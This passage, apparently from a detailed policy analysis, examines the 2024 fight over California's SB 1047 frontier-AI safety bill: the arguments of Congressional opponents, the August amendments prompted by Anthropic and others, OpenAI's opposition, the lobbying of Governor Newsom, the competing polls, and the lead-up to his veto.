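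The description of the bill was correct, but SB 1047 was only one of many AI bills before the Legislature. Wiener replied that Congress often combines related proposals into one large package, while California legislators usually vote on them separately. He listed nine other AI bills, on subjects including election deepfakes, sexual images and automated discrimination. The session had begun with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still pending. He added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those bills. Newsom signed 17 AI bills that year, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, so SB 1047 did not prevent action on present harms.

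The lack of evidence for catastrophic harm was a stronger argument. NetChoice also made it, telling Newsom that there were no real-world examples of anyone misusing a model to cause mass casualties. Wiener cited an expert who had tested one model's knowledge of biological weapons and said that such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" in a year. Gandhi went further, writing that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". Even if that was true, assistance in a test falls short of an actual attack.

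The bill's threshold was above every model then released, so both sides were arguing from models it did not cover. A clean record for existing models could not show that larger ones would be safe. Supporters had no direct evidence about larger models either and were extrapolating from a trend. The dispute was partly about whether legislators should act on an extrapolation when the possible damage is so great.

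NetChoice also cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and therefore pose no existential threat. This finding does not address the bill's central concern, because a model could help someone with a weapon without learning anything on its own.

Lofgren and Eshoo proposed that the federal government instead try to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction by controlling the physical tools needed to make them. This would help whether or not the attacker used AI, and it would not burden software developers. But it would not cover cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which need little more than a computer. Physical controls and safety tests can also work together, since neither is likely to stop every attacker.

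### Open release

The members of Congress repeated the arguments about shutdowns and modified copies that industry opponents had been making since the spring. Lofgren also cited the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president. In July it had recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for new risks but not restrict them for the time being. Lofgren cited this advice fairly, and she allowed that the dangers of releasing a model might one day justify restrictions. But the advice was about what the government should do "at this time", while the bill applied to models that did not yet exist.

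Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that the bill would not keep dangerous models away from Californians, because anyone in California could download a model published in another state. This is true of developers beyond the bill's reach, but it is less persuasive for the few companies able to afford a covered model, since nearly all of them did business in California.

Many of the bill's academic supporters used open models in their own work, and they agreed with Ng that such models help safety research. They accepted that liability might lead companies to keep some models closed, and wrote that this "would not be a bad thing" if the risks were unreasonable. Ng and Li worried about losing useful models through excessive caution, while the supporters worried that a dangerous model could not be taken back once it was released.

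### Whether the matter was federal

Lofgren and Eshoo had often defended California's right to make its own rules. They reminded Rivas that they had protected the state's privacy and clean-air laws from attempts in Congress to override them. They argued that AI was different because it affected the whole country and its competition with China, and because only the federal government could negotiate international rules.

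The argument about treaties is sound, but a state safety law would not have prevented the federal government from negotiating a treaty. Gandhi pointed out that Congress can override state law whenever it chooses. The members could therefore have let California act and replaced its law later. In her statement, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, Pelosi described Congress as still considering "if and what standards and guardrails" to adopt. Wiener wrote that, apart from its action against TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks".

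One possible advantage of delay was that, if Congress later passed different rules, companies would not already have spent heavily on complying with California's.

The two members supported some parts of the bill, including its public reporting requirements and CalCompute, though they noted that CalCompute's funding was unclear. They also supported its whistleblower protections, citing a report that OpenAI had illegally stopped staff from raising safety concerns. After the veto, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation tried to hold the bill's congressional opponents to this support by asking them to lead on national whistleblower protections (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). In her statement on the day of the veto, Lofgren repeated that the issue belonged to the federal government and said that Congress was "moving on AI governance"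 (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill*, 2024).

### Who cited whom

Li's op-ed and Lofgren's first letter appeared a day apart, and Lofgren did not cite Li. Pelosi cited both on 16 August, along with the letter from the eight members. She offered little analysis of the bill's provisions and referred readers to Li, whom she called one of the world's top AI thinkers. She did not mention a16z's investment in Li's company.

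Five days later, OpenAI cited Pelosi and the other members in its letter opposing the bill, quoting Lofgren twice (OpenAI, 2024). It also wrote that Pelosi and members of California's delegation had warned of "significant unintended consequences" that could stifle innovation and harm the American AI ecosystem. Pelosi had used almost the same words, but she was summarising a prediction from Professor Li's op-ed.

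The trade associations also cited members of Congress. CCIA (2024) cited Pelosi and the eight members, NetChoice cited the delegation's letter in a footnote, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* cited Lofgren and Khanna.

Lovely called this laundering, in which false claims start with a16z and pass through more reputable people until others repeat them as fact. Gandhi wrote that the members' arguments "clearly echo" industry talking points, but he left open whether they had done so intentionally.

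Whoever drafted the eight members' letter to Newsom had probably read Mozilla's letter to legislators or spoken to someone who had. On 8 August Mozilla wrote that some outcomes were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify". A week later the members wrote that it was "difficult if impossible to certify certain outcomes", in a passage that Roll Call quoted. That would fit Lofgren and Eshoo's statement that their staff consulted open-source developers. Lofgren and a16z also both used Meta's decision to withhold a model from Europe as a warning, but this is weaker evidence of a connection, because the press had reported the decision in July and either could have found it independently.

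The timing is also weak evidence of a plan. Pirate Wires noted that figures from Silicon Valley, academia and Washington all came out against the bill in the same week. But the Assembly Appropriations Committee was about to decide on it, an obvious time for any opponent to speak.

The members of Congress coordinated with each other. They signed joint letters, and Lofgren's letters of 7 and 19 August listed the same committee aide as their contact. Their letters do not show that a16z or any other company wrote or requested them. The other links in the chain are open citations, which are normal in politics. The chain made the opposition look more independent than it was. Newsom's office could have counted Li, nine members of Congress, OpenAI and several trade associations as separate voices, although many of them were relying on Li's op-ed or on the work of one committee's staff.

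## The AI companies' positions and the August 2024 amendments

OpenAI did not publicly oppose SB 1047 until 21 August, but other large AI companies had been writing to legislators since at least June, and they wanted different things. An organisation can tell a California committee that it opposes a bill, opposes it unless amended, supports it if amended, or has concerns. An organisation that chooses "oppose unless amended" is at least nominally offering to bargain, because it implies that the right changes would end its opposition.

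### Google, Meta, IBM and Microsoft

According to Transformer's summary of the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis for 2 July, IBM opposed the bill outright, Google opposed it unless amended, and Meta had "concerns". Google and Meta used stronger language in their letters than these positions suggest. The California news organisation CalMatters reported that Google had predicted the bill would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing AI. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and discourage companies from releasing open models.

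Meta had a particular reason to worry about responsibility for modified copies, since people had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times.

Microsoft sent legislators a long letter too. CalMatters grouped Microsoft with the technology giants that opposed the bill but quoted none of the company's arguments.

CalMatters found that Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote little about the bill's whistleblower protections. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI earlier that year, supported the bill partly because of those protections. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without the required approval, and that a law like SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. The companies may have written little about the protections because attacking them would have invited questions about such cases, or because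 they had no strong objection to them.

### Companies and their trade associations

A company could oppose the bill through its trade association. Because the association signs the letter, legislators cannot tell which members asked for it, which went along and which disagreed. This is useful to a company that has publicly promised to test its models for safety and does not want to be seen fighting a law that would require such testing. But associations lobby on dozens of bills a year, and a company may remain a member for reasons unrelated to any one bill.

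Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, shows why membership in an association that opposed the bill is weak evidence that a company wanted to kill it. Transformer listed Anthropic among the companies linked to the opposition, directly or through an association. Within weeks, Anthropic offered to support the bill on stated conditions, while the associations continued to oppose it.

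### Anthropic's July letter

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if legislators made all the changes it listed. If they made only some, it said it "may or may not" support the result.

Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core". Companies training the most expensive models would have to adopt a safety and security protocol, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work. Anthropic already had such a plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and considered it a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. It asked legislators to remove or narrow much of the rest:

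- the Frontier Model Division;
- the uniform-pricing rule;
- the "know your customer" checks on buyers of large amounts of computing power, which Anthropic said duplicated federal requirements;
- whistleblower protections for contractors, and for employees reporting anything other than false statements or a breach of the company's own protocol;
- the mentions of perjury and criminal penalties;
- the catch-all category of critical harm.

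Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to punish a company for inadequate precautions when nothing had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own policy, and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. It warned that a state agency with no experience of building AI models might write the wrong rules and then enforce them.

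Anthropic proposed to rely mostly on deterrence. Each company would decide what to put in its protocol. If a defect in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to adopt, publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

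This was still far from the "zero liability at the model layer" that Midha of a16z had called for. Anthropic agreed that courts should not blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer cannot prevent that. But Anthropic argued that a developer can train an AI model to refuse, and so has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. The argument works best for closed models, because their refusals last.

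Deterrence makes good use of what developers know about their own systems, but it works poorly when the damage is very large. A developer with $2 billion can lose no more than $2 billion, whether its model causes $3 billion of damage or $300 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit adds the least deterrence when the harm is greatest. Anthropic also thought its plan should appeal to sceptics, who could skip precautions against risks they did not believe in "at their own peril", but a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

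### What changed on 15 August

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 15 August with amendments that met many of these requests. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) gave 20 August as the expected date of the floor vote, but the Assembly amended the text again on 22 August and voted on 28 August. The table compares the 3 July text with the final version.

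| Provision | Old text | New text | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | A new office to review certifications, issue guidance and accredit auditors | No division; the Government Operations Agency issues guidance and rules for auditors, and a nine-member board approves regulations | Anthropic; a16z had objected to the division's powers |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Anthropic wanted courts to apply reasonable care after a catastrophe; a16z and Mozilla had criticised the old standard as vague |
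| Attorney General's powers before harm | Penalties for any breach, from 2026 | Penalties only after harm or theft, or for an imminent threat to public safety; court orders to comply remain available | Anthropic, which wanted narrower powers still |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, at a cost above $10 million | Anthropic; a16z had complained that there was no dollar threshold |
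| Annual certification | Under penalty of perjury | A signed statement without that penalty | Y Combinator, a16z and Anthropic had objected |
| Safety protocol | A copy to the Frontier Model Division | A redacted copy to the public and the Attorney General | Anthropic |
| Uniform pricing | Required | Removed | Anthropic |

Several requests overlapped, so the last column cannot show whose argument persuaded Wiener. He had told a Y Combinator audience in July that he was open to dropping the division, according to CalMatters.

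The Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, took over part of the abolished division's work, the guidance, which developers could decline to follow. The blogger thezvi noted in *Guide to SB 1047* that the governor and both houses would appoint the new board, with seats for open source, industry, AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons experts. This bureaucracy was smaller than the July text proposed but larger than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic would have given the agency only the power to raise the thresholds so that the law covered fewer models.

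An example shows how the Attorney General's powers changed. Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a model, and its safety protocol includes no test for help with biological weapons. No one has been hurt and no attack is imminent. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the computing cost, or $20 million, once the penalties took effect in 2026. Under the final text, the Attorney General could not have sought a penalty but could have asked a court to order the company to write an adequate protocol. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could have done neither, because the company would have decided what its protocol contained. The missing test would have mattered only if someone later used the model in a catastrophe.

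Supporters of early enforcement therefore lost the fine but kept the court order. The order may be enough for a company that is willing to comply but has misjudged what is reasonable. It does less to deter a company that expects nobody to check, because a company that is caught would have to do little more than it should have done from the start. The yearly audits made checks more likely.

The new $10 million condition for fine-tuning matched Anthropic's request only for the cheapest covered models. Anthropic had proposed $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, so its threshold for a model that cost $1 billion to train would have been $100 million. Under the final text, a company that spent $50 million modifying such a model, and used enough computation, would have become a developer with its own safety duties, whereas Anthropic's version would have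 left the original developer responsible for the modified copy. Startups that modify other companies' models therefore had reason to prefer Anthropic's version, while a company such as Meta, which gives its models away, had reason to prefer the bill's.

Anthropic lost on other points. The bill kept the "know your customer" checks, the whistleblower protections for contractors and the catch-all category of harm. It also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident. Anthropic had asked for 15 days, arguing that a short deadline would distract the people responding to the incident.

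### Anthropic's second letter

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). The company now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this".

In his letter to Newsom, Amodei laid out the bill's advantages and drawbacks and urged the state to avoid overreach if it became law. People often describe the letter as an endorsement, but it was slightly less than that, because he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

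Amodei ranked honesty from developers high among the bill's advantages. Several leading developers already had safety plans, but nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results. He also thought the bill would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk, not only in more powerful models. He thought AI could enable serious misuse in as little as one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time.

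Amodei still worried about indirect enforcement. The agency's guidance was voluntary, but its requirements for auditors were binding, and auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. If the agency handled this badly, the audits could bring back some of the prescriptive rules that legislators had just removed. He also called the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred "a vector for overreach", though a much narrower one than before.

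The letter is useful evidence on two disputed points because Anthropic expected the law to cover it. Anthropic wrote that the cost of compliance was feasible for companies like itself and that the bill would largely exempt smaller ones. But Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it already had a safety policy of the kind the bill would require, so the law would have cost it less than a rival without one. That is a reason to be careful with its estimate of the burden on others, but its claim about smaller companies is correct under the bill's thresholds.

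### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener the same day in a letter headed "OPPOSE" and sent a copy to Newsom. He supported developing advanced models safely, but argued that only the federal government should regulate them. He wrote that federal agencies had the expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the country would be less well protected if states competed with them for scarce specialists. He did not object to states addressing deepfakes and biased hiring software.

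Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. This is nearly true. Kwon mentioned the bill's safety protocols, the Attorney General's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models, but as examples of work he thought the federal government should do. He identified no flaw in how any of them would operate and suggested no new wording.

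According to Silicon Republic, Wiener also said that OpenAI had acknowledged the bill could be implemented. This overstates OpenAI's position, because the company never said whether it could comply.

A preference for federal rules is coherent, especially on weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. But OpenAI could point to little at the federal level that would do what SB 1047 would. Kwon cited three bills in Congress that the company had endorsed. By his description, one gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to computing for research, and the third supported AI education. None of those purposes involves requiring developers to test a model before releasing it. He also cited President Biden's executive order, which a later president could revoke. The Republican platform already included a pledge to revoke it, as Wiener had pointed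 out to the founders at Y Combinator.

Fortune noted in July that some of the companies resisting the bill had earlier called for regulation. The two positions can be consistent, because a company may want one national law rather than fifty state laws. A general call for regulation is therefore weak evidence of which bill a company will accept.

### Changes or defeat

Few opponents softened their position after the amendments. Lofgren, Eshoo and most trade associations, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, stayed opposed. Elon Musk, who had not been part of the campaign against the bill, supported it in a personal capacity, although his company xAI was likely to train a covered model. Of the companies that had declined to support the bill in July, Anthropic changed its position most clearly.

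Wiener's supporters could conclude that most opponents had always wanted to defeat the bill. Legislators had removed the perjury penalty, the Frontier Model Division and "reasonable assurance", three of the features that opponents had attacked most, but gained almost no support by doing so. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had written on 2 August that the bill "as currently drafted" would not achieve its goals, which suggests that another draft might, but the firm did not propose one.

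Anthropic's experience also somewhat supports this reading. In July the company attributed the broad opposition largely to provisions outside the bill's core safety measures, and predicted that removing them could win wider support. Legislators then removed several of them, but the main opponents barely changed their positions.

But legislators had made only about half the changes Anthropic wanted, so its prediction was never fully tested. Opponents could also answer that the amendments had missed their main objections, so they had no obligation to switch sides. The bill still held the original developer responsible for most modified copies of its model, which was Mozilla's complaint and a large part of Meta's. Amodei thought supporters of the bill shared the blame, because they had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process".

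Each reading fits some of the opponents. Anthropic wanted changes, as its conduct after 15 August confirms. Google's formal position left room for a deal, and different wording could have met Mozilla's complaint, at least in principle. No wording could have satisfied OpenAI, because it objected to any state law on the subject. The same was true of a16z if Midha's demand for zero liability was the firm's real position. The trade associations had asked California since March to leave the matter to the federal government, which would have required withdrawing the bill. Their detailed complaints could still be sincere, and some were correct, but fixing them was unlikely to end the opposition.

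### The final votes

The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Nine Republicans voted no, as did seven Democrats, including Evan Low, whose district was in Silicon Valley. Two Republicans voted yes. The Speaker, Robert Rivas, also voted yes, despite the letter Lofgren and Eshoo had sent him nine days earlier. Fifteen members did not vote.

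News reports that day gave lower figures. Ghaffary (2024), writing for Bloomberg, reported the vote as 41–9, and KQED printed both 41–9 and 41–16 in the same article. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* said the bill had "squeaked by". Forty-one is the smallest majority that can pass a bill in the 80-seat Assembly, so these were probably early counts from before other members had added their votes.

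The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments on 29 August by 30 votes to 9, according to the official bill history. The Senate had passed a stricter version of the bill in May by a much wider margin.

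## Lobbying the governor in September 2024

After the Senate accepted the amendments on 29 August, Newsom had a month to decide on the bill. KQED's *California Blinks* reported that industry insiders on both sides, local members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities lobbied his office heavily during that time. In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, he said that the outcome of such a bill "depends on who the last person on the call was".

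Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his while the bill was in the Legislature. If so, he had spent the summer negotiating with companies and committees without hearing what the governor wanted.

### The requests for a veto

On 27 August, the day before the Assembly vote, eight organisations had already written to Newsom to ask for a veto. They were Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the R Street Institute, the Bay Area Council, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Context Fund, Engine and TechFreedom. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) and NetChoice (2024) reproduce the same text.

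SIIA (2024) and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) jointly wrote to the governor on 30 August to ask for a veto. The California Chamber of Commerce sent its coalition's veto request on 6 September, and the National Venture Capital Association sent its own on 12 September. Individuals could sign an *Open Letter* online that also asked for a veto.

| Date (2024) | Letter | Signatories | On the August amendments |
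|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August | R Street Institute, NetChoice and six others | 8 organisations | Made "in good faith", but no cure for the bill's main fault |
| 30 August | SIIA and CTA | 2 organisations | No mention |
| 6 September | California Chamber of Commerce coalition | 14 organisations | Changes "at the edges of the bill" |
| 12 September | National Venture Capital Association | 1 organisation | No mention |
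| By 16 September | *Open Letter* | 228 names | No mention |

The four letters from organisations carried 25 signatures from 23 organisations, because the National Venture Capital Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group each signed two letters. The California Land Title Association, whose members insure property titles, joined the Chamber's coalition although it had no obvious stake in frontier AI. It may have been supporting an ally.

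The Chamber's coalition made the doubtful claim that it was "the widest range of stakeholders" ever to unite against a single AI bill. Unlike SB 1047, another 2024 bill, on AI discrimination, drew opposition from nearly 100 companies in many industries, including Pfizer, Blue Shield of California and the dating app Bumble, according to KQED.

Chamber of Progress said in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) that its corporate partners have no vote on its positions. This is the group's own account, and it has reason to please the partners it depends on.

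### How well the letters described the bill

The eight organisations' main objection was that SB 1047 "regulates model development instead of misuse". This was accurate, and no amendment could have changed it without abandoning the bill. Their next sentence, which said developers would have to provide "reasonable care" that their models would not create harm, was less careful. It appears to have been written about the old standard, "reasonable assurance", with only the term replaced.

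SIIA and CTA went further and told Newsom that developers would have to "attempt the impossible" by anticipating and mitigating every possible misuse. The final text required only reasonable care against critical harms. The two associations named no specific provision and did not mention the amendments. They also predicted, without explaining how, that the bill would restrict red teaming, in which testers look for a model's flaws by trying to make it misbehave. A company might test less if the results could later be used against it in court, but SB 1047 would also have made it illegal not to test.

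The bill's opponents had a better argument, which Lofgren had made to Wiener in August, that the science of measuring AI risk was still at an early stage. They preferred to let the federal AI Safety Institute develop standards through voluntary work with the leading companies.

They wrote that the bill would "inevitably" lead innovators to consider doing business elsewhere, and that if this did not happen, American companies would struggle to keep their international lead, so no outcome could have counted against their prediction.

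The Chamber's coalition described more of the bill than the others did, which left more room for error. It wrote that critical harms still included "automated phishing campaigns", in which software sends fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, but hardly any phishing does enough damage to meet the bill's definition of critical harm.

The coalition also complained that a developer would be responsible for the result if someone else fine-tuned its model on data about chemical or biological weapons that the developer had never used. This was an odd example, because the final text gave the original developer its strongest defence in that case.

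The coalition made a stronger argument when it repeated its objection from the spring that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto. But trade associations had also objected to the performance test in the bill's early versions, which was meant to measure something other than size.

The eight organisations identified a real problem with the $100 million threshold. The bill measured a model's cost at average cloud prices, and they pointed out that large customers negotiate their own terms and discounts, so it is unclear what the average would be. A company planning a training run of about $100 million might not have known whether the bill applied, though one planning to spend $20 million would have known that it did not. The organisations overstated the problem when they wrote that developers would be subject to "regulatory whim", because developers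 would have made the cost estimate themselves.

They were also right to complain that little remained of CalCompute, the one part of the bill that Chamber of Progress had liked.

The National Venture Capital Association did not discuss any of the bill's provisions in its letter. It explained that venture funds usually last ten to fifteen years and support young companies through years of losses. This is somewhat relevant to the bill, since investors who commit money for that long have reason to dislike a legal standard that no court has yet applied to AI. The rest of the letter repeats phrases from the coalition letter that the association had signed six days earlier, including a warning that the bill would only "hamstring businesses".

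### Arguments chosen for Newsom

Much of this material dated from the spring, but the September letters also had passages aimed at Newsom himself. The Chamber's coalition quoted his warning at a Berkeley symposium against chasing "a shiny object". It also reminded him that California was home to 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, 21 of them in San Francisco, and closed by quoting Pelosi. The eight organisations criticised the bill by telling him that a European official had called it essential to aligning California's AI policy with Europe's.

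The coalition also offered Newsom alternatives to signing the bill, saying it would support a similar executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps based on new safety standards from the AI Safety Institute. It urged him not to let the "unknown outcomes of upcoming elections" rush him, arguing correctly that California could still legislate in 2025 whoever won. But several of its members had spent months asking the state to defer to the federal government, and they gave no details of a state law they would accept.

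### The open letter

By 16 September the *Open Letter* listed 228 signatories, although at least four people appeared twice. The first three were the Berkeley computer scientists Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia. Yann LeCun signed as a New York University professor without mentioning his job at Meta. Most of the others were startup founders, engineers and investors. Employees of Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI signed too.

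The letter, a few short paragraphs long, predicts that the bill would stifle open-source AI and have a "chilling effect" on investment and small businesses, but it does not refer to any provision. a16z had made the same predictions, with the same phrase, in its own open letter that summer. Two a16z partners and the chief technology officer of its cryptocurrency arm also signed the September letter. Whoever drafted the September letter had probably seen a16z's, but this does not show that the firm organised it.

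Some signatories added comments, a few of them more substantial than the letter. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argued that the duty of reasonable care would freeze safety practices in their current state. A company worried about lawsuits would copy its rivals, because a new method might look negligent if it failed. Under the final bill, a company could have defended a better test in court, but a cautious lawyer would probably have preferred the common practice.

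Jeffrey Quesnelle, founder of the AI startup Nous Research, wrote that his company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. This was more direct evidence of relocation than a16z had offered in August, when it cited companies that had moved for other reasons. But the bill would have imposed safety duties on his company only if it was training a covered model.

### Hired lobbyists

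Venture capital firms hired lobbyists to fight the bill, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Jason Kinney drew the most attention of those hired. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece written after the veto, named him as a16z's lobbyist and called him a "Newsom confidant". Lovely had earlier written that a16z hired one of the governor's closest advisers. The two reports are not independent, because Lovely wrote his article with Transformer, and both favoured the bill. Neither article gave Kinney's fee or reported what he told the governor.

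Capitol Weekly's *Top 100* ranking of people in California politics put Kinney at number 36. He had worked in the state Senate and for an earlier governor before he co-founded the lobbying firm Axiom Advisors in 2019. Someone with his connections can get a client's case heard late in the process, when, by Newsom's own account, it might matter most. Such access makes influence more likely, but it is not evidence that Newsom changed his mind.

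The AI companies had also been building up their presence in Sacramento. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist there in the spring of 2024, KQED reported. Technology companies lobbied alongside the California Chamber of Commerce, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Among elected officials, San Francisco Mayor London Breed warned that the bill would damage the city's economy, and Lofgren personally lobbied lawmakers, according to SiliconANGLE.

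### Ron Conway

The investor Ron Conway gives large sums to Democrats, and Capitol Weekly described him as someone Newsom listens to "on all things tech", although he seldom appears at the Capitol himself. Transformer wrote that Conway was close to both Pelosi and Newsom and had "reportedly lobbied hard to kill the bill", which is plausible given his position. It added that he had seemingly threatened to ruin Wiener's career over the bill, but that claim needs better evidence, since Transformer did not quote any threat or name anyone who had heard one.

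Transformer treated Conway's investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral as a motive. Those investments gave him an interest in the outcome, but they did not show which outcome would have benefited him, because OpenAI and Anthropic had taken different positions on the bill.

### Why the filings do not show the cost

Companies that lobby in California report their spending to the Secretary of State every quarter. The reports give total spending and list the bills and agencies concerned, but they seldom show how much went to each. CalMatters (2024) found that Google's report for July to September covered more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several state agencies, without breaking down the spending.

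Google spent $10.7 million in those three months, its highest quarterly total in California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) put spending by Facebook and Google from January to June at nearly $800,000, on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. Google alone then spent more than 13 times as much in half the time. SB 1047 reached its final votes that summer, but the timing alone does not show that the bill caused the increase.

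SB 1047 probably explains little of Google's $10.7 million in lobbying spending. Google was also fighting AB 886, a bill that would have forced technology platforms to pay news outlets. Wiener thought the company's lobbying looked more focused on journalism funding than on SB 1047, LAist reported. His opinion deserves weight because he would have gained by blaming his defeat on Google's money. The spending covered 30 bills, and there is no reason to think Google divided it equally among them.

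Statewide totals are even less useful because they include spending by oil companies, unions and nonprofits with no interest in AI. All interests spent nearly $168 million on lobbying in the third quarter, up from the previous record of more than $131 million in the spring, according to CalMatters.

Companies had until 31 October, a month after the veto, to file their lobbying reports for the third quarter, so while Newsom was deciding, the public could not see how much each company had spent.

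On 13 September, Google gave $107,500 to the campaigns of Lieutenant Governor Eleni Kounalakis and 39 legislators, including Wicks. That was more than a third of what it had given to state campaigns since the previous January, according to disclosures compiled by CalMatters. Newsom was not among the recipients. The legislators had already voted on SB 1047, so the donations could not have changed those votes, though Google may have hoped for goodwill on later bills.

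### The supporters' campaign

Supporters lobbied Newsom too. Lovely reported that more than 100 researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic backed the bill, and employees of leading AI companies told the governor that its requirements were "feasible and appropriate". Some of them were contradicting their employers, which makes their support more telling than a founder's signature on a letter against regulation. They were well placed to judge whether companies could run the tests, but less qualified to judge how courts would interpret reasonable care. A few of their colleagues had signed the opposing letter, so nobody can say what most employees thought.

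In late September, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 and stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". The Los Angeles Times reported that they included Mark Hamill, Shonda Rhimes, Pedro Pascal and J.J. Abrams, and that some of the signatories were prominent Democrats. Fran Drescher, president of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, also signed. The union had just won protection against AI copies of performers, according to Fortune (2024). SB 1047 would not have added to that protection. The actors had no special knowledge of AI risk, but they could draw attention to a technical bill, and a Democratic governor might not want to disappoint them.

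The National Organization for Women also wrote in support of the bill. By the supporters' count, more than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September and more than 7,000 signed a petition. Chamber of Progress responded with an AI-made rock song, asking Newsom to "veto the chains that hold us down".

Pluribus News reported that a Senate tally of formal positions listed over 150 opponents, more than three for every supporter. Such a tally favours the side with more organisations. It counts a two-person startup the same as a union with thousands of members, and it omits people who telephoned.

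### The polls

Both sides also claimed public support. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28 per cent of respondents in favour of SB 1047 and 46 per cent against. Polls for the bill's sponsors and their allies found large majorities in favour, including 77 per cent in the David Binder poll for the Center for AI Safety. Differences in the polls' questions can explain the 49-point gap between 28 and 77 per cent, which is too large to be sampling error.

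The Chamber's poll described fines on small startups before asking respondents for their view. Under the bill's thresholds, hardly any small startup could have been fined, so respondents who opposed such fines were objecting to something the bill would rarely have done. Even with this description, about a quarter of respondents took neither side.

The supporters' polls described the catastrophic harms the bill was meant to prevent. This description was closer to the bill's text, but also the most favourable way to introduce it, since few people would tell a pollster they oppose preventing mass casualties. Respondents who heard only about the harms did not have to weigh the cost of audits or the chance that companies would stop releasing free models.

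Fortune reported that a YouGov poll in September found nearly 80 per cent support for the bill, but did not give the wording of the question. The poll covered voters across the country, most of whom could not vote in California's elections for governor. Transformer reported that 77 per cent of "Californians" supported the bill, but the David Binder poll that produced this figure covered only likely voters.

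Together, the polls suggest that many people liked the idea of AI safety rules and disliked the idea of punishing small companies, and the same person could hold both views. To find out what voters thought of SB 1047 itself, a pollster would have had to describe its thresholds and duties accurately and give each side's best argument. Support in such a poll might have been well below 77 per cent but still a majority.

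A percentage in favour also does not show how much voters cared. Transformer wrote that voters had said they would hold Newsom personally responsible for a future AI catastrophe. That is easy to say about a disaster that has not happened, and it gave Newsom little idea of how much support he would lose by vetoing the bill, because voters had many other reasons to like or dislike him.

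## The veto and how far the campaign explains it

### What Newsom said before he decided

Newsom gave his fullest public view of SB 1047 on 17 September, twelve days before the veto. He was on stage with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at Dreamforce, its annual conference in San Francisco. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said of AI, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He thought signing the wrong bills over several years could have "a profound impact" on California's competitiveness, and he said he was weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical.

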